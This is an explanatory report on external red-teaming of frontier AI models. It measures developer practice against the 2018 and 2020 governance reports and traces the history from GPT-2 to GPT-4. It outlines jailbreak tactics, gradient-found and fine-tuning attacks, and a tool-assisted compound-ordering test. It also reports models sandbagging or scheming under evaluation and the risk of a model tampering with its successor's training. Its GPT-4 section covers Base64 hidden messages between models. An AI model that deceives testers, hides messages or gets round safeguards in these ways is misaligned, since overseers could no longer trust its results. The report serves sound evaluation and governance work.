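# External red-teaming of frontier AI models, measured against the 2018 and 2020 governance reports

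## What red-teaming is and who counts as external

Red-teaming is a structured effort to find flaws in a system or an organisation by thinking and acting like an attacker. AI developers use it to look for harmful behaviour in their models, and several also let outsiders do this, often before a model goes on sale. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

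*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) asked developers to run red-team exercises and share their methods. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which had the same two lead authors, had made related requests. It is hard to judge how far companies have complied without clear definitions, because people use "red-teaming" for several different activities and "external" for testers with very different amounts of freedom and access.

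### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 2001 the Pentagon set up formal red team units, and a school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge assumptions in their own side's planning. These teams tested plans and the beliefs behind them as much as equipment.

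Red-teaming spread to computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators act as attackers against classified systems. A security red team today may scan a network for weaknesses, send staff fake emails, or try to talk its way into the building.

With language models, the usual exercise is much narrower. Testers type prompts to try to get the model to produce something false or harmful. Majumdar and colleagues object that the developer has already built the product before this starts, so nobody on the red team gets to ask whether it was a good idea, or what happens when it is used by real people and connected to other software. They want red teams involved from a project's inception to its retirement. That may be a lot to ask of one practice, but the 2020 report's definition also covered plans and organisations, so a company that has only had experts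 attack its chatbot has done part of what that report called red-teaming.

### Four ways to test one claim

Suppose a company announces that its new model will not help anyone make a dangerous pathogen.

A red team tries to get a model to help with requests it is meant to refuse. Its members pose as vaccine researchers, split a forbidden question into innocent-looking pieces, switch languages, and continue until the model gives real help or time runs out. They then hand over any prompts that worked.

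A capability evaluation measures what the model can do, whether or not it would normally agree to do it. The distinction matters because the company's claim could be true of a model that lacks the knowledge or of one that has it but refuses to share it, and users could get past a refusal the week after release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes an evaluation in which the company gave a panel of specialists a model that does not refuse. The specialists worked through biological scenarios they had devised and scored how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves, compared with a novice. OpenAI calls this "expert probing" and reserves "red-teaming" for stress tests of particular safeguards. Others use the terms less carefully, and Majumdar and colleagues report that the field has no consensus on what AI red-teaming should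 cover.

An auditor checks the company's claim, and might do so without prompting the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's records, technology and conduct to establish whether its statements are accurate or whether it meets a standard. For the pathogen claim, an auditor would want to know which version of the model the company tested, whether the filter it tested is running in every product that uses the model, and what happened to any results that looked bad.

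Outsiders have carried out parts of an audit. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible to estimate the worst case. Few outside bodies have the infrastructure to repeat that work, so the company asked outside assessors to review its method and results, and it changed the training process after their comments. The research organisation Transluce agreed to a similar review in late 2026. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. In both arrangements outsiders scrutinise the company's evidence, but they do not take the wider look at conduct and standards that a full audit requires.

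A bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a flaw. The company does not choose who takes part, so it may hear from people it would not have thought to invite. But it still sets the prices and decides what counts as a flaw. A bounty is a way of recruiting and paying red-teamers, and a bounty hunter testing the pathogen claim would do much the same work as the red team above.

### Why a failed attack proves less than a successful one

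If a tester gets a working protocol out of the model, the transcript proves the company's claim false. If the tester gets nothing, the claim may be true, or the tester may have lacked time or skill. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes the general point that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system that the tester sees only from outside.

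Finding no successful attacks gives little assurance that a model is safe. Suppose 300 independent attempts all fail. If one attempt in a hundred would succeed in the long run, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, so the tester can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. That is not very reassuring for a product with hundreds of millions of users. The calculation also wrongly assumes that real attackers draw their attempts from the same pool as the testers. An attacker looks for one trick that works. If that trick is a universal jailbreak, a single way of prompting that defeats the safeguards across a class of harmful requests, everyone else can copy it, and the average over the testers' 300 prompts is no longer a useful measure of the risk.

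Apparent successes also need checking, because a model can write a confidently worded protocol that would fail in the laboratory, and a tester without laboratory training may mark it as dangerous. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, expect that giving testers more time and deeper access would reduce both such overestimates and missed dangers.

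A failed attack is more informative the stronger the attack was. If skilled people with months to work and full access to the model's internals cannot extract the protocol, that is decent evidence that it is hard to extract. The same result after an afternoon with the public chatbot is very weak evidence. Anyone reading a report of "no serious issues found" therefore needs to know who did the testing and what they could see.

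### Kinds of external tester

An external tester is a person or body that the developer does not employ. Money may still change hands.

Some external red-teamers are individual experts whom the company selects and contracts, like the specialists on OpenAI's biology panel. The public mostly learns of their findings through the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards.

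Evaluation organisations bring their own staff and methods. METR, a nonprofit, measures what AI systems can do on their own and what risks follow. Others are businesses, such as the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists Accenture among the company's evaluators, along with METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio.

Governments also have testers, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which don't depend on fees from the companies they test. Brundage and colleagues credit these testers' pre-release work with finding safety problems that developers then fixed.

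The last group is researchers with no tie to the company, who test whatever they can buy or download. They don't need permission to publish, but no agreement protects them if the company objects to their attacks on its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends legal "safe harbours" for good-faith research partly for this reason.

Testers who are not employees of a company can still depend on it. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 classify the outputs of unreleased models, and any work the tester produces by using them, as confidential and require the company's written approval before publication. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors (some decline) and says that no payment depends on the result. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. Neither rule addresses a tester's need to stay on good terms with the company. In its *Frontier Risk Report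 (February to March 2026)*, METR says that it needs good working relationships with the companies and that this influenced how hard it pushed back on redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it judged neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment. A government institute or an unpaid academic has less reason to hold back criticism, but still needs the company's permission to see a model before release unless a law requires access.

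### What a tester can see

Researchers borrow their terms for access from software testing. With black-box access, a tester sends inputs and reads outputs. With white-box access, a tester can examine the whole model, including its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Grey-box access is anything in between. In practice, companies divide access into finer levels than these three.

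The lowest step is *the public product*, and according to Brundage and colleagues most third-party assessment still stops there. This is a form of black-box access, which *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends as the minimum any auditor should have, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system and the same test keeps working when the developer changes the architecture. But the public product's filters can hide what the model can do, and its usage limits may keep the sample too small for firm statistics. Harm may also have begun by the time a tester finds the flaw.

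*A pre-release interface* lets testers find the problem while the company can still fix it or hold the model back. Testers often get a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at one point in its training, which may differ from the version customers receive. Early access also doesn't help with the ambiguity in the pathogen example. When a model fails to explain how to culture a virus, it can be hard to tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has been trained to refuse.

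Testers can distinguish these by using a version of the model without safeguards, usually called a helpful-only model because its developer has trained it to answer any request, including harmful ones. If even this model cannot guide someone through the protocol, the company's claim is well supported. If it can, the claim depends on the safeguards, and testers need to attack those separately. For GPT-5, OpenAI let outside groups in biology and cybersecurity test with the safeguards on and off.

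A low score from a helpful-only model can still mislead if the model is sandbagging, that is, deliberately underperforming because it has detected a test, since its answers would look like those of a weaker model. OpenAI reports that outside assessors identified cases of sandbagging or scheming by reading the *raw chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it answers and which companies often hide from users. But this text might mislead too. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models asked to justify a decision tend not to describe their actual reasoning, and the same may be true of a chain of thought. Sources also classify access to it differently. Charnock and colleagues count it as black-box access and *Frontier AI Auditing* counts it as grey-box, so a claim that testers had "grey-box access" could mean several things.

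A tester with access to *weights and internals* no longer has to rely on what the model writes. Charnock and colleagues point to log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next word, so a tester can estimate its tendencies directly instead of sampling answers repeatedly. Gradients show how to alter an input so that the model moves towards failure, and a program can use them to find attacks that no person would think to type. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on an open model and trying the results on the closed ones. A tester can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further. A small number of harmful examples can remove most of a model's safety training, which gives the tester an idea of what a thief with a stolen copy could do.

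Access to a model's internals can also provide some evidence that a failure is absent, which prompting alone cannot. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may flatter its users' politics. A tester who can only prompt the model can collect conversations in which it doesn't do this, while a tester with access to the internals can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal state. If the classifier fails, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. Casper and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that such methods were imperfect and hard to scale.

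Companies worry that access this deep could leak trade secrets or let someone reconstruct the model. Charnock et al. and Casper et al. both think the risk is manageable if testers work through a controlled interface or on the company's premises. Casper et al. point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities on that basis.

A tester can use *company records and staff* to learn what even a complete view of the model would not show, such as whether the monitoring covers every place the model runs, who approved the release, and what the internal tests found. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists possible sources, including system logs, approval emails, board minutes, and informal conversations with employees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testers who see only the final checkpoint, the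 version about to go on sale, come too late for some of the worst risks, because companies use their models internally long before release. A model in internal use might, for instance, try to tamper with its successor's training.

Late in 2026 companies began to admit embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company with access to its systems and people. Anthropic started giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for secure on-site work and discussions with employees.

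The steps do not always come in this order. For METR's assessment in early 2026, four companies supplied raw chains of thought and much non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally, but not weights. Charnock and colleagues prefer to rate access to the model and information about it separately. They add time as a third scale because a tester with one to three weeks will often find only the obvious problems, however much the company shares. Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret an audit's result without knowing what access the auditors had. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces four months of work inside OpenAI by a team of six, under terms that apply this principle by allowing Apollo to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

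## What the 2018 and 2020 reports asked for

Both reports are older than nearly all the testing arrangements described so far. In February 2018 nobody was selling a chatbot like today's, and even in April 2020 the second report's examples of AI that needed checking were mostly things like self-driving cars and medical software. The methods the reports discuss barely existed for AI, so many of their ideas appear as questions or as proposals for a pilot. If an idea was raised only as a question, a company that didn't adopt it can't be said to have fallen short.

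### The 2018 report: borrow from computer security

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues asked how people might use AI to attack others and what could prevent such attacks. They considered only technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years, and they left out accidents and the effects of companies racing each other.

The 2018 report began at a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Miles Brundage, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, chaired it with Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft attended, along with specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and law. They met under Chatham House rules, so participants could repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which countermeasures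 seemed useful and tractable, to focus the report. The report took months of further research and had 26 authors from 14 institutions, by Cussins's (2018) count in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*.

The 2018 report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, made four general recommendations. The third was to find best practices in fields with more experience of technology that can be used for good or ill, especially computer security, and apply them to AI. Its example was extensive red-teaming, which participants in the workshop behind the report considered "clearly valuable". The fourth was to involve more kinds of people in the discussion, including civil society groups, national security experts, ethicists and the general public.

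The research agenda that follows is more specific. Under the heading of learning from the cybersecurity community, it says AI developers should make extensive red-teaming a priority to "discover and fix" security vulnerabilities and safety issues, especially in critical systems. Red-teaming is the only item on the list that the report recommends outright, and it phrases the other five, including secure hardware and the confidential reporting of flaws, as questions. Even so, the report presents the whole list as topics for further research, to be implemented "as appropriate", and describes itself as exploratory.

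The 2018 report left much about red teaming to be worked out. Its appendix describes a red team as made up of security experts, members of the organisation, or both, so the definition does not require an outsider. The report presents red teaming as a good fit for adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs designed to make a model fail. Researchers had written many theoretical papers on such attacks, but systematic stress-testing of AI systems in real use had "only just begun".

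The next questions in the appendix are who should be responsible for red-teaming, how to give them an incentive, what skills an attacker needs, and how to get organisations to act on what a red team has learned. The appendix doesn't explicitly include the question of who should pay, though that is surely part of it. Sharing a red team's lessons with other organisations open to the same attack would help them, but it could also give criminals the method.

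One open question in the 2018 report is whether red-teaming can detect most serious vulnerabilities or whether the attack surface is too broad. If it is too broad, the recommended "discover and fix" approach will only ever cover part of the problem. The question is harder now than it was in 2018 because a language model accepts any text.

The appendix discusses outsiders mainly as people who report flaws. In computer security, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the vendor privately and allows time for a fix before publishing it. Brundage and colleagues asked whether AI should have the same norm, how much notice a finder should give, and what "patching" would mean for an AI system. They also asked whether developers should pay bounties for AI flaws, and whether a government or charity could pay when the developer would not.

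They came closest to independent inspection in a passage on sharing dangerous capabilities among trusted organisations. Members of such a group might agree to random inspections by one another or by an outside agency they had all accepted. These inspections would have been a condition of joining the hypothetical group, and had little to do with checking companies' public claims.

### The 2020 report: claims that others can check

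By 2020 more than 80 organisations had published principles for ethical AI, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether they followed them. Brundage and colleagues therefore looked for ways to support "verifiable claims", meaning statements that are precise enough to be proved false and that can be tested against evidence. They made ten recommendations on institutions, software and hardware. The first three, on auditing, red-teaming and bounties, are the most relevant to outside testing.

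The 2020 report also grew out of a workshop, held in San Francisco in April 2019, and it lists 35 attendees. It acknowledges that fewer than a third of them were women and that the meeting lacked racial, geographic, political and other kinds of diversity. Specialists drafted the parts they knew, and external reviewers read some parts, but nobody formally peer-reviewed the whole report. The final version has 59 authors.

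#### Auditing

A developer can have good reasons to keep information private, such as protecting trade secrets or personal data, or keeping dangerous details from people who would misuse them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, the 2020 report, accepts these reasons but raises the concern that they also encourage companies to evade scrutiny. It proposes giving a third-party auditor "privileged and secured access" to the private material. The auditor would then tell the public whether the company's claims were accurate, without disclosing the material itself. The auditor would need enough information to judge the claims and strong incentives to be truthful.

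*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) noted that AI had no established auditing techniques and suggested borrowing from aviation and nuclear power, where assessors use a framework called Claims, Arguments and Evidence. The developer starts with a broad claim, for instance that the system is safe for a certain use, and breaks it down into narrower claims. For each one, it supplies evidence and an argument for why that evidence supports the claim. A sceptical auditor can then challenge any of these steps. The section on hardware adds that an auditor could compare a company's computing power with the amount it reports using on a project, to uncover unreported work.

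*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) made a modest recommendation, that a coalition of interested parties set up a task force to study how outside audits might work and who could fund them. The report sketched four possible arrangements, ranging from an independent body with government-backed powers to punish to a company auditing itself and publishing some of the results. It did not choose between them or settle who should pay, but it insisted that private auditing should complement government regulation, not replace it.

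#### Red-teaming

The 2020 report recommended that organisations developing AI run red-team exercises and "share best practices and tools for doing so". Developers often fail to foresee how their systems will go wrong or how people will abuse them, which the report called "unknown unknowns", and someone who did not build a system may find it easier to think like its attacker. Few developers at the time had expertise in adversarial machine learning or in threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system and how. The report's definition of a red-team exercise was still in use in 2023, when OpenAI quoted it in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*.

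The 2020 report considered in-house red teams valuable because AI systems differ a great deal and such teams know their own company's products. It also proposed experimenting with a community of professional red-teamers from different organisations, focused on one well-defined kind of AI. Members could publish best practices and analyse cases together, and they would learn to recognise attacks that work on many systems. Small companies could also share the cost of a team that none of them could afford alone.

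Proprietary information is an obstacle to pooling. Companies that build similar products have the most to learn from each other's failures, but they are also direct competitors. The 2020 report gave self-driving cars as an example of a field where pooling would be both very appealing and very difficult. As a fallback, it proposed shared outlets for information that is not proprietary. Competition law is another obstacle, since rivals who exchange commercially sensitive plans may break it. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), a shorter article by twelve of the 2020 authors, suggested that an independent third party could do the red-teaming to address this concern.

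A footnote qualifies this recommendation, warning that collaboration might make everyone's methods too similar and create "a false sense of security". If every company runs the same attacks, they will all miss whatever those attacks don't cover. Sharing tools is still worthwhile, particularly for developers who would otherwise have none, but shared tools are a poor substitute for testers who think differently from each other.

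#### Bounties

The third recommendation was to pilot "bias and safety bounties". Outsiders who noticed a problem in an AI system had little incentive to report it and no formal way to do so. Journalists, civil society groups and users complaining on social media had exposed many flaws. Software companies had already paid many millions of dollars for reports of security bugs.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) argued that bug bounties would not transfer neatly from software security to AI. Developers would have to decide how much to pay for reports of biased outputs compared with unsafe ones, and avoid rewarding the wrong sort of work. A flaw in a model may also have no ready fix, but the paper argued that a company might pay for the report anyway, because users benefit from accurate documentation of what a system gets wrong. It also argued that a bounty programme would give little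 assurance without an explicit policy for handling reports, since a company can run a public bounty while keeping the submissions private.

### Attackers inside, auditors outside

To explain what bounties add, the 2020 report contrasts them with red-teaming, which it describes as "focused on bringing internal resources to bear". In this scheme, red-teaming is mainly a way for a company to learn about its own weaknesses. Auditors are independent and have privileged access, so that other people can learn whether the company's claims are true. A year later, Avin and colleagues made the same distinction in a diagram that placed red-teaming among developers' internal practices, and auditing, bounties and incident sharing among the forms of external scrutiny.

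The distinction changes what counts as compliance. A company that keeps a large in-house red team, fixes what the team finds and publishes its methods has done everything the two reports firmly asked of it on red-teaming, even if no outsider ever tested the model. If another company invites fifty outside experts to attack its model under confidentiality agreements, and decides for itself which findings to publish, it has gone beyond what the reports firmly asked, but the public still has to trust the company's account of the results. Much of what people now call external red-teaming resembles this second case, and it fits neither half of the 2020 scheme very well.

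"Toward Trustworthy AI Development", the 2020 report, argues that governments should fund computing power for academics, partly because of the "considerable value in independent third parties stress-testing the models developed by others". It notes that outsiders can test a model remotely without much computing power, but might find more if they could run their own copy. It also suggests that auditors might one day assess the quality of a company's red-teaming. The report clearly supports attacks by outsiders, but it does not recommend that companies let outsiders attack unreleased models.

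### The seven requests

Together the two reports contain seven requests that bear on testing AI models, some made with much more confidence than others.

1. Developers red-team their systems extensively. This is firm, and the plainest request in either report, though neither explains how much testing would be "extensive".
2. Developers fix what red-teamers find. This is also firm, but it depends mostly on the words "discover and fix" from 2018. The 2020 recommendation mentions only exploring risks and leaves repairs to the surrounding discussion.
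3. Developers share their methods and tools. The request is firm in 2020. Two years earlier it was still a question, because of the danger of teaching attackers.
4. Red-teamers from different companies form a community. This is tentative, since the authors thought it would be beneficial "to experiment with" one.
5. A wider range of experts takes part. The 2018 authors asked for this firmly, but they were talking about discussions of AI misuse. For testing itself the request is tentative, and rests mainly on the 2020 proposal to draw red-teamers from different backgrounds.
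6. Outsiders get bounties and channels for disclosing flaws. The 2020 authors firmly wanted pilots of bounties. Anything permanent is tentative, as is a general norm for disclosure.
7. Independent parties get secure, privileged access to check developers' claims. The argument for this is among the most developed in the 2020 report, but the request is tentative because the authors asked only for a task force to study it.

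The firmest requests are the ones a company can meet on its own, while those that would let someone else verify its claims are mostly tentative. A developer could therefore have an excellent record on the first three requests and still leave the public almost as dependent on its own account as before, so the seventh request deserves more weight in any comparison than its cautious wording suggests.

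### What the reports leave open

Neither report gives a figure for how long testing should take. The 2020 report says that red teams help organisations improve security "before and during deployment", which would cover testing that starts a year before release or the week after.

The 2020 report is nearly as vague about the depth of access. "Privileged and secured access" could mean reading internal documents or examining a model's weights. The report's list of things to audit includes the level of privacy protection, how a developer tested for safety, and where its data and labour came from. An auditor could investigate much of that from company records, so a tester who demands the weights today is asking for something the report does not specify.

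The 2020 report says that auditors' results "might be made publicly available", but it gives red-teamers no right to publish. It doesn't discuss whether a company may remove passages from a report, or what a tester should do when the company disputes a finding.

Neither report gives testers any power over a release. The 2020 report's glossary borrows a definition of responsible AI development that includes a willingness to delay a release until someone has established that the system poses no risk to the public, but the decision to delay is the developer's. In 2021, Avin and colleagues went a little further, writing that auditing can only build trust if failures carry "meaningful consequences", though they didn't specify what these should be.

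A company could give one expert a single day with a model, keep the findings to itself and release the model regardless, without clearly going against the wording of any of the seven requests. Criticism of short testing periods or heavy redaction therefore has to rest on a further standard, such as what testers say they need to reach a reliable conclusion.

Brundage and colleagues also acknowledged that narrow claims are easier to verify than the general ones people care about, so a company can prove its score on a safety test much more easily than it can prove that its product is safe. They noted that even a checkable claim may go unchecked, and that if someone does show it is false, the people it harmed may lack the power to get anything changed. They concluded that regulation would have to make developers provide evidence for important claims.

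### The authors and where they went

OpenAI published its own note with each report but did not commit to anything specific in either. Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2018 report, signed *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), which describes red-teaming and the confidential reporting of flaws as practices "we should consider implementing in our own research". *Improving verifiability* (2020) lists the 2020 report's ten recommendations and says OpenAI is "looking to adopt several of these mechanisms in the future", without naming which.

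Amodei and Clark left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic in 2021, with Amodei as chief executive. Beth Barnes, who was at OpenAI when she contributed to the 2020 report, later founded METR and is its chief executive, according to METR's *Beth Barnes* page. Anthropic and METR, one of the best-known outside testers, are therefore led by people who worked on these proposals when there were few frontier models to test.

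Brundage went from Oxford to OpenAI, which he left in October 2024. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that in January 2026 Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits of AI companies. Brundage told Kahn that nobody forces companies to work with outside experts and that the companies "kind of write their own rules". In *The Launch of AVERI* he traces the institute's aims partly to the 2020 report. Several of his co-authors from that time, including Charlotte Stix, now at Apollo Research, joined him on the auditing framework he published with the launch. His criticism is well informed because he worked at OpenAI, but he also raises money to promote the remedy he proposes.

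The 2020 report cannot be read as a set of promises by most of these people or their organisations, because its title page states that being listed as an author does not imply endorsement of every point, except for the five corresponding authors. Brundage and Avin are among those five, but Clark and Barnes are not. Amodei was not an author of that report. He co-wrote the 2018 report, but his name comes last in a list ordered by contribution. The note he signed for OpenAI that year, whose strongest wording was "consider", is better evidence of what he thought a company should do.

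## The first outside testers, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023)

In 2019, between the two reports, OpenAI let outside researchers study GPT-2 before releasing it in full. The language model could continue any passage of text that a user typed in. OpenAI announced it in February but held back the largest version for fear that people would use it to produce misleading news and spam in bulk. It released larger and larger versions until November, and during those months shared the full model with four outside research groups. One, at Cornell University, studied how readily people believed articles generated by the model. Another, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, looked at how extremists might use it.

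Researchers from both groups co-wrote OpenAI's final report on the release, so outsiders helped describe the results. Their work was closer to social science than to red-teaming, since GPT-2 had no safeguards to attack. It was also unusually easy to check because OpenAI eventually published GPT-2's weights, which it did not do for GPT-3, DALL·E 2 or GPT-4.

### DALL·E 2

OpenAI released its next language model, GPT-3, to a limited group of vetted developers and companies while scholars were still probing it for bias. When a reporter asked whether that made sense, Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI's policy team said the company had so far done both in parallel and that "maybe that should change for future models" (Vox, *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images*, 2022).

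In February 2022, before releasing DALL·E 2, which turns a written description into a picture, OpenAI invited 23 external researchers to look for flaws in it. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) dates the company's external red-teaming from this model and counts its work on GPT-3 and the programming model Codex as preliminary risk assessment. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes the earliest efforts as mainly manual.

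The testers got round the defences against sexually explicit pictures by using what Ahmad and colleagues call visual synonyms, which are descriptions of permitted things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the defences before launch.

The testers also had some influence on the launch. One of their main suggestions was to limit the first release to trusted users, and OpenAI did so. Vox counted about 400 people with access, a mix of OpenAI's staff and board members and hand-picked academics and artists, none of whom could use the pictures commercially. The preview began in April, and on 18 May OpenAI loosened the limit, announcing in its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) that it would admit up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list.

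Miles Brundage, by then OpenAI's head of policy research, defended releasing a model with known biases. He told Vox that nobody had a foolproof answer to bias, so much of the work was being open with users about the remaining problems. He also argued that a limited release would expose problems that researchers could not predict. But he acknowledged that some of his colleagues also wanted the model out because they saw competitors catching up. The Vox writer doubted that the hope of learning from users was a strong enough reason to launch, given how many problems researchers already knew about.

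### The experts who tested GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, began recruiting outside experts the same month, and released the model on 14 March 2023. The system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* is the fullest account of the months before release, though OpenAI wrote it. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision, far longer than the few weeks that later testers often got.

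More than 50 experts took part. Their fields included chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, fairness, law, economics, education and healthcare. Others specialised in AI alignment or had worked on preventing abuse of online services. OpenAI thanked 41 testers by name, including Andrew Lohn, who co-wrote the 2020 report.

OpenAI quoted the 2020 report's broad definition of red-teaming, but it brought in the experts to test only the model. In a footnote, it acknowledged also using the term for milder kinds of testing, such as looking for unusual inputs that make the model misbehave. It said it was working on clearer terms to avoid giving false assurance, and credited the advice to Heidy Khlaaf, another co-author of the 2020 report. OpenAI later gave the US standards agency NIST a narrower definition, which covers only "AI systems and products".

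OpenAI chose the experts for their research or experience in particular areas of risk, so they were not a cross-section of the people who would use GPT-4. It acknowledged that this favoured people with advanced degrees or careers in industry. Most had ties to English-speaking Western countries. The company thought its choice had probably affected how testers interpreted some risks and how they probed the model's politics and values. It also thought it had favoured risks that academics and AI firms were already worried about, although the exercise was meant to find risks no one had anticipated. OpenAI also designed and tested the safeguards mostly in English and from an American point of view.

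#### Which GPT-4 they saw

The GPT-4 system card compares two versions of the model. The first, GPT-4-early, was trained to follow instructions but had very few safeguards. The second, GPT-4-launch, is the version OpenAI released to the public. The outside experts used GPT-4-early and, later, versions with unfinished safeguards. The base model, trained only to predict text, was too awkward for them to use well.

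OpenAI does not list GPT-4-launch among the versions the experts saw. It ran adversarial tests on that version on 10 March, four days before release, but describes them as internal.

Early access gives developers time to act on what testers find, but Ahmad and colleagues note that some findings will be out of date by launch and an early model may be less capable than the finished one. The experts' results are therefore better evidence of what GPT-4 could do than of how safe the released product was.

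### What they found

To assess weapons risks, the testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. They found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without any loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the main danger was the model's ability to collect public but hard-to-find information and explain it to someone without scientific training. GPT-4 could also criticise a user's plan for acquiring materials, and it named suppliers that were more likely to break US export rules.

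The model's answers in this area were often vague or impractical, and longer ones tended to contain more mistakes, particularly when a tester asked for step-by-step instructions for a radiological device. The testers could not get it to engineer a new biochemical substance. OpenAI did not publish how many people or questions the comparison with search engines involved, so outsiders cannot tell how typical a saving of several hours was.

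One tester, a university researcher, got further by connecting GPT-4 to other software. The tools could search the scientific literature, look up molecules, propose modified versions of a compound and check whether a commercial supplier stocked it. The tester asked for an unpatented substance similar to a leukaemia drug, and the system found some for sale. The tester then ordered one. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the supplier had recognised an academic customer or made a mistake.

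The leukaemia drug was a harmless stand-in, but OpenAI acknowledged that the same method could find alternatives to dangerous compounds. This is probably the most useful result in the system card, because it concerns what GPT-4 can do when built into a larger system, which testers would have missed if they had only typed questions into a chat window.

The results in cybersecurity were more reassuring. GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities if the program was short enough to process all at once, but it was poor at writing code to exploit them. It was also bad at finding targets for a phishing campaign. However, it wrote convincing emails when given background on a particular person, and one tester used it to draft messages aimed at a company's employees.

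OpenAI reported that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many domains, especially with a human editor. It gave plausible suggestions when asked how to set two factions of a group against each other. It could also write in favour of autocratic governments in several languages, responding to slight hints in the prompt about what the user wanted. Its tendency to invent facts made it less useful to propagandists who needed to be accurate.

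The testing also revealed bias. Some versions hedged when asked whether women should be allowed to vote. GPT-4-early wrote jokes that mocked a man for being Muslim and using a wheelchair, but GPT-4-launch refused. OpenAI warned that such refusals can create a different bias if a model declines to insult one group but agrees to insult another.

All of these findings are qualitative. OpenAI picked the examples by hand and stated that the exercise did not comprehensively evaluate all possible risks. The findings show that GPT-4 could do certain things at least once, which was the main thing the company needed to know at that stage, but not how often it would do them.

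### From findings to fixes

The clearest link between a finding and a fix is in chemistry. An expert wrote the opening of a document that introduced a plain-language recipe for making a dangerous chemical at home, and GPT-4-early continued it with the steps. OpenAI collected more training data on requests of this kind, and GPT-4-launch refused the same prompt.

OpenAI also used the experts' prompts more generally in safety training. A separate instance of GPT-4 graded the model's answers, using a written rubric to classify each one as a proper refusal, a harmful reply or something else. OpenAI rewarded the model in training for refusing prompts known to be harmful and for answering prompts known to be safe. Red-teamers wrote some of these prompts, and others came from users or AI models.

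Some findings led to new tests. Ahmad and colleagues report that testers discovered GPT-4 could read and write Base64, a scheme that turns data into strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. One model might therefore hide a message in text that people would not understand, and another model might recover it. OpenAI then built evaluations to test whether models could do this.

OpenAI found GPT-4 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content. GPT-4 also followed company policy on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice, 29% more often. These figures reflect everything OpenAI did to GPT-4, so they don't isolate the outside experts' contribution. Measuring that would require comparing GPT-4 with a version trained without their prompts, and OpenAI published no such comparison.

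The fixes were also incomplete. OpenAI said that it had reduced the risk in many of the areas the experts identified but that many risks remained. In one example in the system card, GPT-4-launch was asked for an antisemitic statement that Twitter would not remove, and it still wrote one, using a roundabout phrase for Jews. The card also includes a jailbreak that worked on the launch version by using the instructions a developer can write to set the model's behaviour.

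### Could GPT-4 copy itself?

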